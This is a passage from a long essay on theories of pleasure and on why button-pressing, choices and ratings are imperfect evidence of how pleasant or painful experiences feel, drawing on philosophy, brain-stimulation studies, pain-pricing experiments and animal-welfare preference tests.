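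The timing matters too. Heathwood imagines longing for the taste of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he loved as a child, and finding it far too sweet when he finally gets some. He wanted the taste for its own sake, but only until he had it. Someone might also wish he were smelling roses while he is in fact smelling them without noticing. He wants some smell of roses or other, but he has no attitude to the one he is getting. Heathwood's final definition excludes all these cases:

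A sensation is pleasant at a given moment if and only if the person feeling it wants, at that moment and for its own sake, to be feeling it.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for a quality that all his pleasures shared and could find only that they were in some way "desirable". He defined pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings at least implicitly apprehend as desirable when they experience it. But people don't always desire what they see as desirable. A man may recognise that lying in the sun is worth having for its own sake and feel no urge to stay there. Sidgwick also described pleasure as a feeling that stimulates the will to sustain or produce it, in a passage quoted in *What does pleasure want?* (Tooming, 2022).

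### What pressing can show

Only the simplest of these theories gives the button much support, because pressing is good evidence of what a subject is disposed to do. But Olds's rats had to press again for each brief pulse, so "continue" doesn't quite describe what they did. They were disposed to get another pulse, and a defender of the button has to treat a run of separate pulses as one state that the rats kept going. That is reasonable at two presses a second, but less so for B-19, who pressed about once every seven seconds, unless each burst of current lasted almost that long.

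Brandt's theory requires a desire for the experience, and a subject who feels drawn to the next pulse may have no desire about the present one. Tooming discusses a related distinction made by Robert Shaver. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had argued against motivational theories by citing cases where a feeling makes people want more of it but gives them no pleasure. Shaver replied that these people may want more stimulation without wanting the feeling it produces. This is a good defence of the motivational theory, but it doesn't support the happy button, because if wanting stimulation is different from wanting the feeling, someone who keeps pressing for stimulation has not shown that he wants the feeling.

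Tooming doubts that the distinction can serve this purpose, because he knows of no evidence that the brain has separate motivational systems for outside stimulation and for feelings. But a single system could motivate someone to seek the next pulse on one occasion and a feeling on another.

To apply Heathwood's theory, an observer must also know why the subject wants the sensation, which a count of button presses doesn't show. Heath's patient with narcolepsy may have pressed partly to stay awake and partly in the hope of an orgasm, and neither would be a desire for the present sensation for its own sake. Curiosity raises the same problem. The philosopher Wayne Sumner gives the example of someone who is pleased to have pins and needles in her legs because she finds the sensation interesting, which doesn't seem enough to make it pleasant. Heathwood answers that if she wants the sensation because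 it is interesting, she wants it for a reason, so her desire isn't intrinsic. The same answer would apply to volunteers who gave themselves electric shocks out of curiosity.

Heathwood thinks that animals can have the desires his theory requires, and points out that we readily say that a rat ran to a trap because it wanted the cheese. But his theory requires the rat to want a taste while tasting it, which is different from wanting cheese. The example shows only that we are willing to credit rats with desires, not that they have desires about their own sensations.

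### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. In the passage that Smithies quotes in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Quinn adds that he doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. He was arguing about reasons for action, and he thought the state might explain why he turns on a radio but "does not make the act sensible".

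With one change, the example also counts against the simplest theory of pleasure. Suppose the man is disposed to keep radios on too, and turns one back on whenever somebody switches it off. Because he is now disposed to continue a state of affairs, the theory implies that he is enjoying himself, but nothing in the description suggests that he is. If we replaced the radio with a button that sent current into his brain, he would press it reliably and score high on a happy-button measurement.

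Smithies adapts another case from the philosopher David Lewis. A madman holds his hand over a flame. He feels the same pain as anyone else would and finds it just as unpleasant, but pain makes him prolong whatever is causing it, so he keeps his hand there. The simplest theory implies that his burn is pleasant.

Parfit's example of an addictive drug is closer to ordinary life. After one injection, a person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes extremely painful if she has to wait more than an hour. She always has plenty of the drug, so she never feels this pain. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful. If she had to press a button to get the drug, she would presumably press it as often as necessary, and an observer who took her presses as evidence of pleasure would be mistaken.

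In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) discusses the radios and the drug and argues that "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it, so whatever a person voluntarily does is by definition what she most wanted to do. In the other sense, people want only what genuinely attracts them. In an example Heathwood borrows from Justin Gosling, Gosling has been working indoors all morning and longs to go for a walk. A note then arrives from an acquaintance in a deep depression, and Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. Gosling most wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, though in the other sense he didn't want to make it at all.

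Heathwood is writing here about which desires make a life go better, but Pallies and Dietz read him as also using genuine attraction to explain pleasure. On this reading, the man with the radios is not a counterexample, because a playing radio doesn't appeal to him.

This reply protects the motivational theory by giving up the link with behaviour that made the theory useful to a defender of the button. Heathwood accepts that genuine attraction is harder to measure, because choices can "float free" of it. He adds that making welfare easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. Even the behavioural sense of desire may give only a ranking, since it defines a desire's strength by what the person would choose if her first choice were unavailable, then her second, and so on.

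Genuine attraction is also hard to define. Heathwood describes it partly as a tendency to view something with pleasure. If that were its definition, his account would be circular, because it would explain pleasure by a kind of desire and that desire by pleasure. Smithies raises a version of this objection. Heathwood can avoid the circle by leaving the attitude undefined, as he does in his earlier paper, where he compares it to giving a sensation a mental "thumbs up". But then nobody has a test for whether a rat has this attitude or is merely disposed to press.

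Smithies also offers a direct counterexample. Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it, is watching a game in a bar. She asks the bartender not to change the channel, and he agrees, but she feels completely numb. Smithies concludes that someone can want an experience, know that she is having it, and get no pleasure from it. The example is less damaging to Heathwood's account of sensory pleasure, because Barbara wants to keep watching in the hope that she will start to enjoy the game, so her desire is not intrinsic.

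A better counterexample would need someone who wants an unpleasant sensation purely for its own sake. Fred Feldman proposed a scientist who makes himself dizzy for research, loses interest in the research, and keeps spinning because he now wants the dizziness itself. Feldman thinks the dizziness might still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that the scientist likes the feeling, since it attracts him for no further reason, and that liking a sensation is finding it pleasant. He compares those who doubt this with his mother, who finds spicy food painful, and imagines her admitting that he enjoys the burn of a vindaloo but insisting that it can't be pleasant because it wasn't for her. Heathwood may well be right about a scientist who welcomes each wave of dizziness. But he wouldn't be right about one who simply found himself spinning again, even if that scientist spun just as often.

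### Pleasures that ask for nothing more

The philosopher David Perry describes a man who passes a garden by chance and enjoys the scent of the flowers without sniffing, lingering or having the least inclination to return. Heathwood accepts this as a good objection to Brandt, because the man enjoys the scent without wanting it to continue. It doesn't refute Heathwood's own theory, which requires only that the man welcome the scent while he is smelling it. But it shows that a pleasure can have no effect on behaviour, so someone who measured pleasure by effort would score this one at zero.

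Some pleasures don't seem to involve welcoming anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many pleasant moods and meditative states, a person is not aware of any object that she desires. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, adds that someone absorbed in a painting or a logic puzzle is unlikely to be thinking that she is glad to be looking at it, and that the thought might spoil her enjoyment. This is a strong objection to any theory that requires such a thought. Heathwood could answer that a mental thumbs up need not be a separate thought and that his definition covers only sensations, but he would still need to explain what makes a cheerful mood pleasant.

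Tooming argues against the assumption that pleasure always motivates us to maintain it. He finds it in Kant, Sidgwick, Brandt and several contemporary writers. One of his counterexamples is what he calls dynamic pleasure, which turns our attention to other things. At a food tasting, a guest who plans to focus on the seafood may enjoy the first few pieces so much that she becomes curious about the other tables.

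Tooming cites two experiments in support of this. In one, people who had watched film clips that put them in a good mood listed more things they would like to do than people who had watched neutral or unpleasant clips. In the other, people in a good mood sampled a wider range of crackers and snacks. He also cites a theory by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier that pleasure signals that we are approaching a goal faster than we need to, so we can make less effort and attend to something else. If that theory is right, a button that worked unusually well could lead someone to stop pressing it sooner.

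A defender of Brandt could say that the guest does want to go on tasting seafood, but that her curiosity is stronger. The experiments don't rule this out, since people in a good mood could look around more and still want the first pleasure to last. Tooming replies that this extra desire explains nothing about what the guest does, so we have no reason to believe in it. That is a fair point, but it shows only that we don't need the desire to explain her behaviour, and she might still report having it.

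His examples of relief and music are more convincing. The pleasure of a sneeze comes from the end of a discomfort and quickly fades. A desire to prolong it would almost always go unmet, and it is not clear why anyone would have one. With music, if a listener's pleasure in one passage made her want to stay with that passage, she would have to give up a little of what she wanted each time the song progressed. Most listeners notice no such conflict. If she had a button that would hold the song on its loveliest chord, she would probably not press it, because the chord is lovely partly for the way it leads to the next one.

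These examples count more against Brandt and the disposition to continue than against Heathwood, because a listener can welcome the chord as she hears it and also welcome its ending. Tooming finds it plausible that wanting to be in a state involves wanting to remain in it, but allows that Heathwood might disagree. Heathwood surely would, since he explicitly distinguishes the two desires in his objection to Brandt.

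### Pleasure as a way of feeling

Most people would say they want a massage to go on because it feels good. According to the motivational theory, it feels good because they want to be feeling it. Heathwood replies that, in one sense, we do want things because they are pleasant. A man orders a beer because he expects to want the taste when he gets it. But Heathwood accepts that once the man is tasting the beer, the taste is pleasant because he wants it. Heathwood admits that this is the less intuitive answer, but thinks it is worth accepting to have a theory that explains what pleasures have in common.

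Felt-quality theories say that an experience is pleasant because of how it feels, and that we normally want it because it is pleasant. G. E. Moore, whom Sizer quotes, held that every kind of pleasure contains "a certain definite feeling called pleasure". But this feeling is hard to find. Parfit compared the pleasures of drinking when very thirsty, hearing music, working out a hard problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and denied that they have any distinctive quality in common.

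Psychologists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tried to settle such questions by training people to observe their own experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the observers' reports depended too much on which laboratory had trained them, so the reports couldn't show whether pleasure was a sensation, a separate element of the mind, or a "tone" that other experiences could have.

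Aaron Smuts argues that all pleasures are alike in feeling good, and that almost nothing more basic can explain what this means. Sizer finds the answer frustrating, because we already knew that many different things feel good and wanted to know what makes them alike. Smuts may still be right. Pleasantness could be like loudness. A trumpet note and a slammed door can have little in common except that both are loud, and their loudness is not an extra sound heard alongside them. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* agrees that conscious pleasure has a feel, though a subtle one, but it treats pleasure itself as a representation of adaptive value, so pleasure can also be unconscious.

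Some felt-quality theorists, including Smuts, think that the feeling of pleasure motivates us by its nature. Even if they are right, pressing the button doesn't show that the subject feels pleasure, because things that aren't pleasant may attract us too. To infer pleasure from a press, an observer would need to know that only pleasure could make the subject press.

### Two days that feel the same

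Pallies and Dietz try to show that motivational theories of pleasure can't avoid the question of feeling. They use "attraction" for whatever attitude such a theory says pleasure depends on, and ask whether attraction always comes with a feeling of its own.

Suppose that being disposed to continue an experience doesn't necessarily come with a feeling. Amy has a wonderful day at an amusement park, riding rollercoasters, eating well and joking with her friends. Twin Amy's day feels exactly the same at every moment, but she is disposed to end everything that Amy is disposed to continue. The simplest theory, that pleasure is whatever we are disposed to continue, implies that Twin Amy is having a miserable day. Bob loses his job, breaks a toe, is left by his girlfriend and cries himself to sleep. His twin feels the same pain and despair, but the theory implies that he could be having an extremely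 pleasant day if his dispositions were the reverse of Bob's. Pallies and Dietz can't make sense of this, and they argue that the problem arises for any attitude that doesn't necessarily come with a feeling, however sophisticated it is.

A defender might reply that two people can taste the same beer and only one enjoy it. But they can share the taste without sharing the whole experience, since the one who hates the beer probably also feels disgust. The twins' days would have to feel exactly the same.

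If attraction does come with a feeling, the twins are impossible, because Amy would feel attraction and her twin would not. But a feeling of attraction common to a rollercoaster, a meal and a joke is no easier to find than the feeling of pleasure that Parfit looked for. A motivational theorist can say that the feeling is subtle, or that there are several feelings of attraction, but a felt-quality theorist can say the same about pleasure. Pallies and Dietz conclude that defenders of motivational theories must either accept that the twins are possible or give up what many of them regard as their best objection to felt-quality theories. They don't claim to have refuted motivational theories.

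Heathwood seems to face the second choice, since he writes in his later paper that genuine attraction and behavioural desire "plainly do differ" in what it is like to have them. That makes his theory more believable, because it is hard to imagine someone ceasing to welcome a sensation while everything feels the same as before. But if attraction always has a feel, he can no longer reject felt-quality theories by arguing that pleasures have no feeling in common.

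### What it takes to keep the button

The happy-button measurement could still work if pleasure is only a disposition to continue something or get it again. But anyone who accepts this view has to say that the man with the radios is enjoying himself, that the madman's burn is pleasant, and that the man who passed the garden got no pleasure from the flowers. The measurement also loses most of its interest, because saying that a rat enjoys the current would only mean that it is disposed to keep pressing, which tells us nothing about how the rat feels. Even then, a simple count of presses would be an inadequate measure, because how fast a rat presses depends on more than how strongly it is disposed to get the current.

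Brandt's and Heathwood's theories avoid some or all of those results, but to use pressing as evidence of pleasure, a researcher would have to show that the subject wanted the feeling and not just the next pulse. Heathwood's theory also requires that the subject wanted the feeling for its own sake while it lasted. Sidgwick's theory and felt-quality theories require evidence about how the experience seems to the subject, and pressing may or may not match how it seems.

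Sizer argues that "pleasure" covers two interacting systems, one for wanting and one for liking. In her view, this explains why philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is the excitement of pursuing something or the contentment of having it. If she is right, pressing the button eagerly might indicate the first kind of pleasure, provided the pursuit feels exciting, without showing whether the subject gets any of the second.

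Smithies reverses the motivational theory and explains desire by pleasure. In his view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it, or displeasure when imagining going without it. A man who desires another pulse may therefore enjoy the thought of it, but he need not enjoy the pulse itself. Pressing the button wouldn't prove that he enjoys even the thought, because Smithies thinks people can be motivated to do things they don't desire to do, such as turning on radios.

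## Why the button misleads, and when choice is good evidence

If pleasure is more than a disposition to get something again, we need a reason to believe that the button a subject presses most is the one that feels best. With ordinary things we usually have one, because we come to want them by liking them. Someone who likes her first ripe mango is drawn to mangoes afterwards, so the fruit she picks is a fair guide to the fruit she enjoys.

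Presses of a happy button measure how much a subject likes the stimulation only if wanting and liking go together. How often she presses depends on how strongly she wants the stimulation, and current in the brain can affect wanting alone. If she presses button A more than button B, she may find A more pleasant, or A may only make her want another press more. The number of presses could be the same in either case, so it can't show which stimulation is more pleasant.

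Critics dispute the claim that current can act on wanting alone. The best evidence for this claim comes from experiments with drugs and lasers in rats, and Shizgal thinks that an electrode instead produces a signal that something is good. But even if he is right, a rat could press very fast and feel little. To defend pressing as a measure of pleasure, someone would have to show that current rarely increases pressing except by making the stimulation feel better, and nobody has shown that.

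The argument shows that button presses are an unreliable measure of pleasure, but the stimulation may still be pleasant. Some of Delgado's patients and the two veterans described feelings that are hard to interpret as anything but pleasure. B-19 may well have enjoyed the stimulation too, but we can't tell from the fact that he pressed the button 1,500 times.

### Searching for the most-pressed button

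Suppose someone wants to find the heaviest of a thousand cats, but can only weigh each cat in its owner's arms. If he picks the pair with the highest reading, he will probably just find a heavy owner, because people's weights differ by far more than cats' do. A researcher who tries many brain sites and picks the one with the most button presses as the most pleasant can make the same mistake.

An invented model shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose that the pressing score at each site is a simple sum:

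pressing score = liking + wanting.

Both quantities average zero, so a site with a liking of 2 is more pleasant than average and one with −2 is less pleasant. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so most sites are near the average and extreme ones are rare. They are also independent, so we can't predict how much the subject wants a site from how much she likes it. The variance of each quantity measures how widely it is spread.

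The researcher finds a site with a score of 4. If liking and wanting both have a variance of 1, each contributes half of the score on average, so the expected liking is 2. Someone who took the whole score for pleasure would overestimate the pleasure by a factor of two.

Now suppose that wanting has a variance of 9. A wanting of 4 is then fairly common, but a liking of 4 is still extremely rare, so most of the score probably came from wanting. To find out how much, we look for the likeliest way of making up a total of 4. For independent normal quantities, this is the combination that makes the following sum as small as possible:

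liking²/1 + wanting²/9.

If we write L for liking, wanting must be 4 − L, so the sum is L² + (4 − L)²/9. It is smallest where its slope is zero:

2L − 2(4 − L)/9 = 0, so 9L = 4 − L, and L = 0.4.

Among sites with a score of 4, liking also follows a normal distribution, in which the likeliest value is the average one. The expected liking is therefore 0.4, and the other 3.6 is wanting. The same reasoning gives a general rule:

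expected liking = score × (variance of liking) / (variance of liking + variance of wanting).

For the two cases, this gives 4 × 1/2 = 2 and 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. In the second case, there is about a one-in-three chance that the subject likes the site less than an average one, despite all her pressing.

The error grows as the researcher tries more sites. The table below compares the most-pressed site with the most pleasant one, with the variance of wanting kept at 9.

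| Sites tried | Expected score of the most-pressed site | Expected liking at that site | Expected liking at the most pleasant site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

In this model, a longer search does find somewhat more pleasant sites, so pressing is some evidence of pleasure. But the gap between the score and the liking grows nine times as fast as the liking does, so the highest count exaggerates the pleasure most. If electrodes occasionally produce far stronger wanting than a normal distribution would predict, the search will tend to find those sites, and they may be hardly more pleasant than average. Heath's patient with narcolepsy had several buttons, and the one he used most frequently often left him impatient and anxious.

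The model understates how well ordinary choices indicate pleasure, because it assumes that liking and wanting are independent. With a variance of 1 for liking and 9 for wanting, the site with more presses is the more pleasant of two random sites 60 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance. If liking and wanting instead have a correlation of 0.8, that figure rises to about 85 per cent. Choosing between mangoes and pears is probably closer to this second case. Nobody has measured the variances or the correlation for real electrodes, so the numbers only illustrate how the error arises.

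### Measuring pain with money

Choices can reveal something about feelings that ratings miss. *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Lancaster University, compared choices with ratings in three experiments with 330 healthy participants. Each participant felt one painful stimulus on the forearm. In one experiment it was a weaker or a stronger electrical pulse, and in another it was five seconds of heat at 48°C or 50°C. In the third, everyone received the 50°C heat, half after an anaesthetic cream and half after a placebo cream, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which cream was which.

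The participants rated their pain on three standard scales, including the usual one from 0 to 10. Then they made a series of choices between 10 Swiss francs without pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. Someone who turned down the pain for 17.50 francs but accepted it for 20 gave it a price of 20 − 10 = 10 francs. A computer then picked one of the choices at random and the experimenters carried it out, so the participants had a reason to choose honestly.

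The table gives the average price and the average rating on the 0-to-10 scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Price with less pain expected | Price with more pain expected | Rating with less pain expected | Rating with more pain expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical pulses | 5.6 francs | 16.4 francs | 49 | 59 |
| Heat | 4.5 francs | 18.1 francs | 39 | 54 |
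| Anaesthetic or placebo cream | 5.2 francs | 20.7 francs | 67 | 56 |

Prices separated the groups far better than ratings did. Garagnani and colleagues report effect sizes (the difference between the groups relative to the spread of the answers) of 1.72, 1.71 and 1.84 for prices, but only 0.45, 0.57 and −0.49 for the 0-to-10 scale. The last figure is negative because participants with the anaesthetic reported more pain than those with the placebo. The other two scales did no better.

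The advantage is even larger than these figures indicate. They seem to be based on the spread across both groups combined, and a large difference between the groups increases that spread. If we use the spread within each group, as is more usual, the effect sizes for prices are above 3 in every experiment. That is surprisingly high, because people differ in how much heat hurts them and in how much they care about 10 francs, and both differences should have made the effect sizes smaller. Other laboratories should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on them. Most participants were students, and income may matter more in a group with a wider range of incomes.

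The researchers knew how strong each stimulus was and who had the anaesthetic, but not how much pain anyone felt. They therefore assumed that people with the weaker stimulus or the anaesthetic felt less pain. This is reasonable, but open to question in the cream experiment, where nearly everyone thought they had the placebo. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that participants expected an anaesthetic to remove the pain completely, so those who had it and still felt something may have reported more pain than they felt. Or perhaps disappointment made the heat hurt more, and the ratings were right. But then it would be odd that the same people were willing to feel it again for about five francs.

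Garagnani and colleagues say that their method targets the motivational side of pain, including the wish to avoid it. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* classes willingness to pay as a measure of decision utility, and the lowest sum that people accept to endure pain belongs in the same category. So the experiments show that decision utility can respond very accurately to the strength of a stimulus, but not that it measures feeling more accurately than a rating does. The experiments also compare different people, who may use a rating scale differently. The researchers chose the two temperatures so that one person who felt both could easily tell them apart, and that person's ratings might have separated them too.

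All four premises of the argument from choice to pleasure are plausible in these experiments. The participants had felt the heat only minutes earlier and knew that they might get it again. They had little reason to accept or refuse it apart from money and pain, and it affected their brains through the skin. None of these conditions holds for a man who presses a button because a current in his brain makes him want to.

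Even if choices are good evidence of pain, they may not be good evidence of pleasure. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, argues that nobody can suffer without some desire for it to end, but people can enjoy something intensely without wanting it to continue. He cites patients with damage to the anterior cingulate, an area towards the front of the brain, who still feel pain but say it no longer bothers them. When researchers inhibit this area in rats, the rats stop avoiding places where they receive painful stimulation. When researchers excite it, the rats avoid places where nothing painful happens.

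The patients are better evidence for this than the rats. We infer that the rats' pain has stopped being unpleasant only because they no longer avoid it, so we are already assuming that unpleasantness and avoidance go together. The rats that returned to the shock rod don't refute Shriver, since he allows that a stronger desire can override the desire for pain to end. If he is right, choice is better evidence about which of two pains is worse than about which of two pleasures is greater.

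### Letting animals choose

Animals can't rate their surroundings, so researchers who want to improve the lives of farm and laboratory animals often let them choose. In a simple preference test, a researcher gives a mouse two kinds of bedding or two drinks and records which it uses more. Researchers can combine several tests to rank many options. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand* reports that mice ranked almond milk first, followed by apple juice, tap water, weak hydrochloric acid and bitter quinine. Quinine's low rank fits the "disgust" reactions that rats show to it.

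A second ranking in the same paper is harder to interpret as a ranking of pleasure. The mice preferred a very weak sugar solution to water, but preferred water to a solution with twice as much sugar. Chance seems a likelier explanation than the extra sugar making the drink less pleasant, because both solutions contained so little sugar.

A ranking doesn't show how much the animal cares about the difference, so researchers also make it work for what it prefers, for example by pressing a lever, crossing water or pushing a weighted barrier. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes these consumer demand tests, in which researchers make the task harder and record how much the animal still takes. They class the thing as a necessity if the animal keeps taking nearly as much, and as a luxury if it soon takes much less.

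Suppose a mouse has to make ten presses for each portion of food and ten for each turn on a running wheel. It earns 50 of each a day, so it makes 500 presses for food and 500 for running. When the number of presses required doubles, it earns 45 portions of food but only 15 turns on the wheel, which means 900 presses for food and 300 for running. The wheel is clearly the luxury, but this doesn't show that the mouse enjoys eating three times as much as running. It has to eat, and part of what it gets from eating may be relief from hunger. It can easily do without the wheel, even if running is a great pleasure.

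*Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* used such a test to find out how much turkeys care about having clean litter. The birds had to push through weighted doors to reach different kinds of flooring. The researchers recorded how many birds pushed the heaviest door, how often they visited each area and how long they stayed, and compared this with how hard the turkeys pushed to reach feed. The birds could leave without pushing anything, so the length of a visit adds useful evidence. A turkey that forces its way in and leaves at once may have wanted to get there more than it liked being there, though it may also have been curious.

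People who use these tests know some of their limits. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that animals do not necessarily choose what is best for their health, and that an animal does not necessarily suffer without something it prefers. For example, a mouse may prefer almond milk to water but still be content with water.

In experiments that Shriver cites, rats pursued or ate more food without liking it more. These results raise a more basic worry about wanting, because a demand test would have recorded a large increase in the food's value.

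This objection is serious for drugs, and perhaps for foods designed to be hard to stop eating. It is less serious for turkeys and litter, because nothing in the experiment acts directly on the birds' wanting, and a bird that has walked on both floors has probably learned which is more comfortable. Wanting also matters for welfare in its own right. A caged animal that tries all day to reach something may be frustrated, even if it would hardly enjoy getting it.

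Animal welfare researchers have drawn on the neuroscience. *What Is So Positive about Positive Animal Welfare?* connects the field's interest in choice with research on motivation and emotion, including work by Berridge and Panksepp. It also discusses giving animals "good life opportunities", which include luxuries such as play as well as necessities such as foraging. A demand test might undervalue play, since an animal may give it up as soon as it requires more effort and still enjoy it very much when it requires none.

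### Ways to repair the inference

Several methods give better evidence of pleasure than a choice alone or a count of button presses, and each removes a different error.

| Method | Error it removes | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Let people choose after trying the options | Wrong guesses about unfamiliar experiences | Errors of memory, motives other than pleasure, and wanting without liking |
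| Ask whether they would skip the present moment | Choosing something unpleasant for its later benefits | How strong the feeling is, and wanting without liking |
| Ask for ratings during the experience | Errors of prediction and memory | Differences in how people use the scale, and moments when they don't answer |
| Measure hedonic reactions, such as facial movements | Dependence on choices and words | Whether the subject feels anything, and most pleasures other than taste |
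| Check whether different measures agree | Errors that affect only one measure | Errors that the measures share |

*Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* describes an experiment in which trying the options first helped make choice good evidence. Participants repeatedly chose between 20 seconds of a memory task, at one of five levels of difficulty, and 20 seconds of heat, at one of five levels of pain, and got what they chose straight afterwards. They chose the heat less often as it became more painful and more often as the memory task became harder, and chose it about 28 per cent of the time overall. Their choices therefore followed how painful the heat was, as the choice heuristic would predict.

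But someone who took the heat instead of the hardest memory task may have been avoiding the embarrassment of doing badly, without finding the task itself worse than the pain. The heuristic still holds if embarrassment was part of how the task felt, but not if he cared only about his score. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* is about how surroundings affect the liking and wanting of heroin and cocaine in rats and people, with opposite effects for the two drugs. Sampling something in one place may therefore be a poor guide to how it will feel in another. Above all, trying an option can't correct a mismatch between wanting and liking, even when the option has been sampled thousands of times, as the current was by Olds's rats.

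The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked 8,500 people, at random times, to write down what they were doing and how long it would last. Participants then answered whether, if there were no bad consequences, they would "jump forward in time to the end of what you're currently doing". They were to imagine that they would still do the activity but not experience it. Someone making tea, for example, would blink and find herself drinking it. The survey is unpublished, but William MacAskill describes it in his book *What We Owe the Future*, and Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip* quotes the passage.

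The participants would have skipped 40 per cent of their lives. For more than a tenth of them, the bad experiences outweighed the good. The sample over-represented better-off and better-educated people, and the survey is hard to assess without a published account of its methods.

The question separates how an activity feels from what it achieves. A student can refuse to give up his revision and still want to skip the experience of revising. Unlike an ordinary choice between two options, the question also gives some idea of where the neutral point is, since someone having a neutral experience should not mind whether she skips it.

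But skipping the present also brings the next thing closer. A child enjoying a card game on Christmas Eve might skip it to get to the presents, and a patient in a dull waiting room might refuse to skip the wait if a painful injection comes next. People may also want to be present for unpleasant moments that matter to them, as the woman nursing her dying father does. And a patient whose electrode makes him crave more current might refuse to skip the stimulation whether or not he likes it, so his refusal would not show that the happy button is pleasant.

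Ratings given during an experience don't depend on what the person wants to do next. Usually, a device prompts people at random moments to report how they feel. In their *Preface* to a book on the psychology of pleasure and pain, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz expected such ratings and physiological measurements to become the standard for accurate measurement. They also proposed that nations monitor pleasure and pain this way in samples of their populations.

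A prompt can miss the moments that matter most. The National Academies point out that people may not answer while watching a child's first steps or having a fight with their spouse. Researchers can instead ask how people have felt since the last prompt, but the answers then depend on memory again. Another method is to have people rate only the worst or best moment and the end. *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* notes that this leaves out less exciting but still important parts of an experience. This method also builds the Peak-End error into a measurement that was meant to avoid errors of memory.

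Adding up or comparing ratings requires further assumptions. The Happier Lives Institute's *comparability linearity and neutrality pilot report* lists two that researchers commonly make: that one person's six means the same as another's, and that the step from four to five is as large as the step from eight to nine. According to the institute, there is very little evidence on either. These assumptions matter less when one person rates two experiences on the same afternoon and we only want to know which was more pleasant.

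Researchers can also ask about wanting and feeling separately. In the phone survey behind *The Qwantify app dataset*, participants reported whether they had just wanted anything, what it was, how intensely they wanted it, and how they were feeling. The choice heuristic would fail for someone who scores high on wanting and low on feeling. But the survey measures how a person feels in general, not how much she likes the thing she wants. To learn that, researchers would have to ask her again when she gets it.

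Researchers can measure hedonic reactions even in subjects who can't answer questions. But taste reactivity, the best-developed method, works only for things in the mouth, and nobody has an equivalent for pleasure from electrical brain stimulation. Smiles and laughter aren't reliable signs of pleasure, since the man who laughed during stimulation eventually asked his doctors to stop.

Every method has gaps, so it makes sense to check whether several agree, but agreement is good evidence only if the methods are likely to go wrong in different ways. In the experiments by Garagnani and colleagues, the 0-to-10 scale and a plain line on which people marked their pain had correlations above 0.9, so the second scale added very little to the first. A third scale, a line labelled with words such as "weak" and "strong", should also have agreed with them. But in the electrical experiment, its correlation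 with the 0-to-10 scale was −0.42, meaning that people who gave a high rating on one tended to give a low rating on the other. That is hard to explain if both scales measured how much the same pulse hurt.

Researchers also can't settle a disagreement between measures by counting how many are on each side. In the cream experiment, all three rating scales showed more pain with the anaesthetic, while two versions of the price measure showed less. But all three ratings may have been raised by the same disappointment, if participants mistakenly expected the cream to do more than dull the pain. Researchers could test this by telling a new group in advance that even the real cream only dulls the pain. If disappointment explains the high ratings, this group's ratings should show less pain with the anaesthetic, as the prices did.
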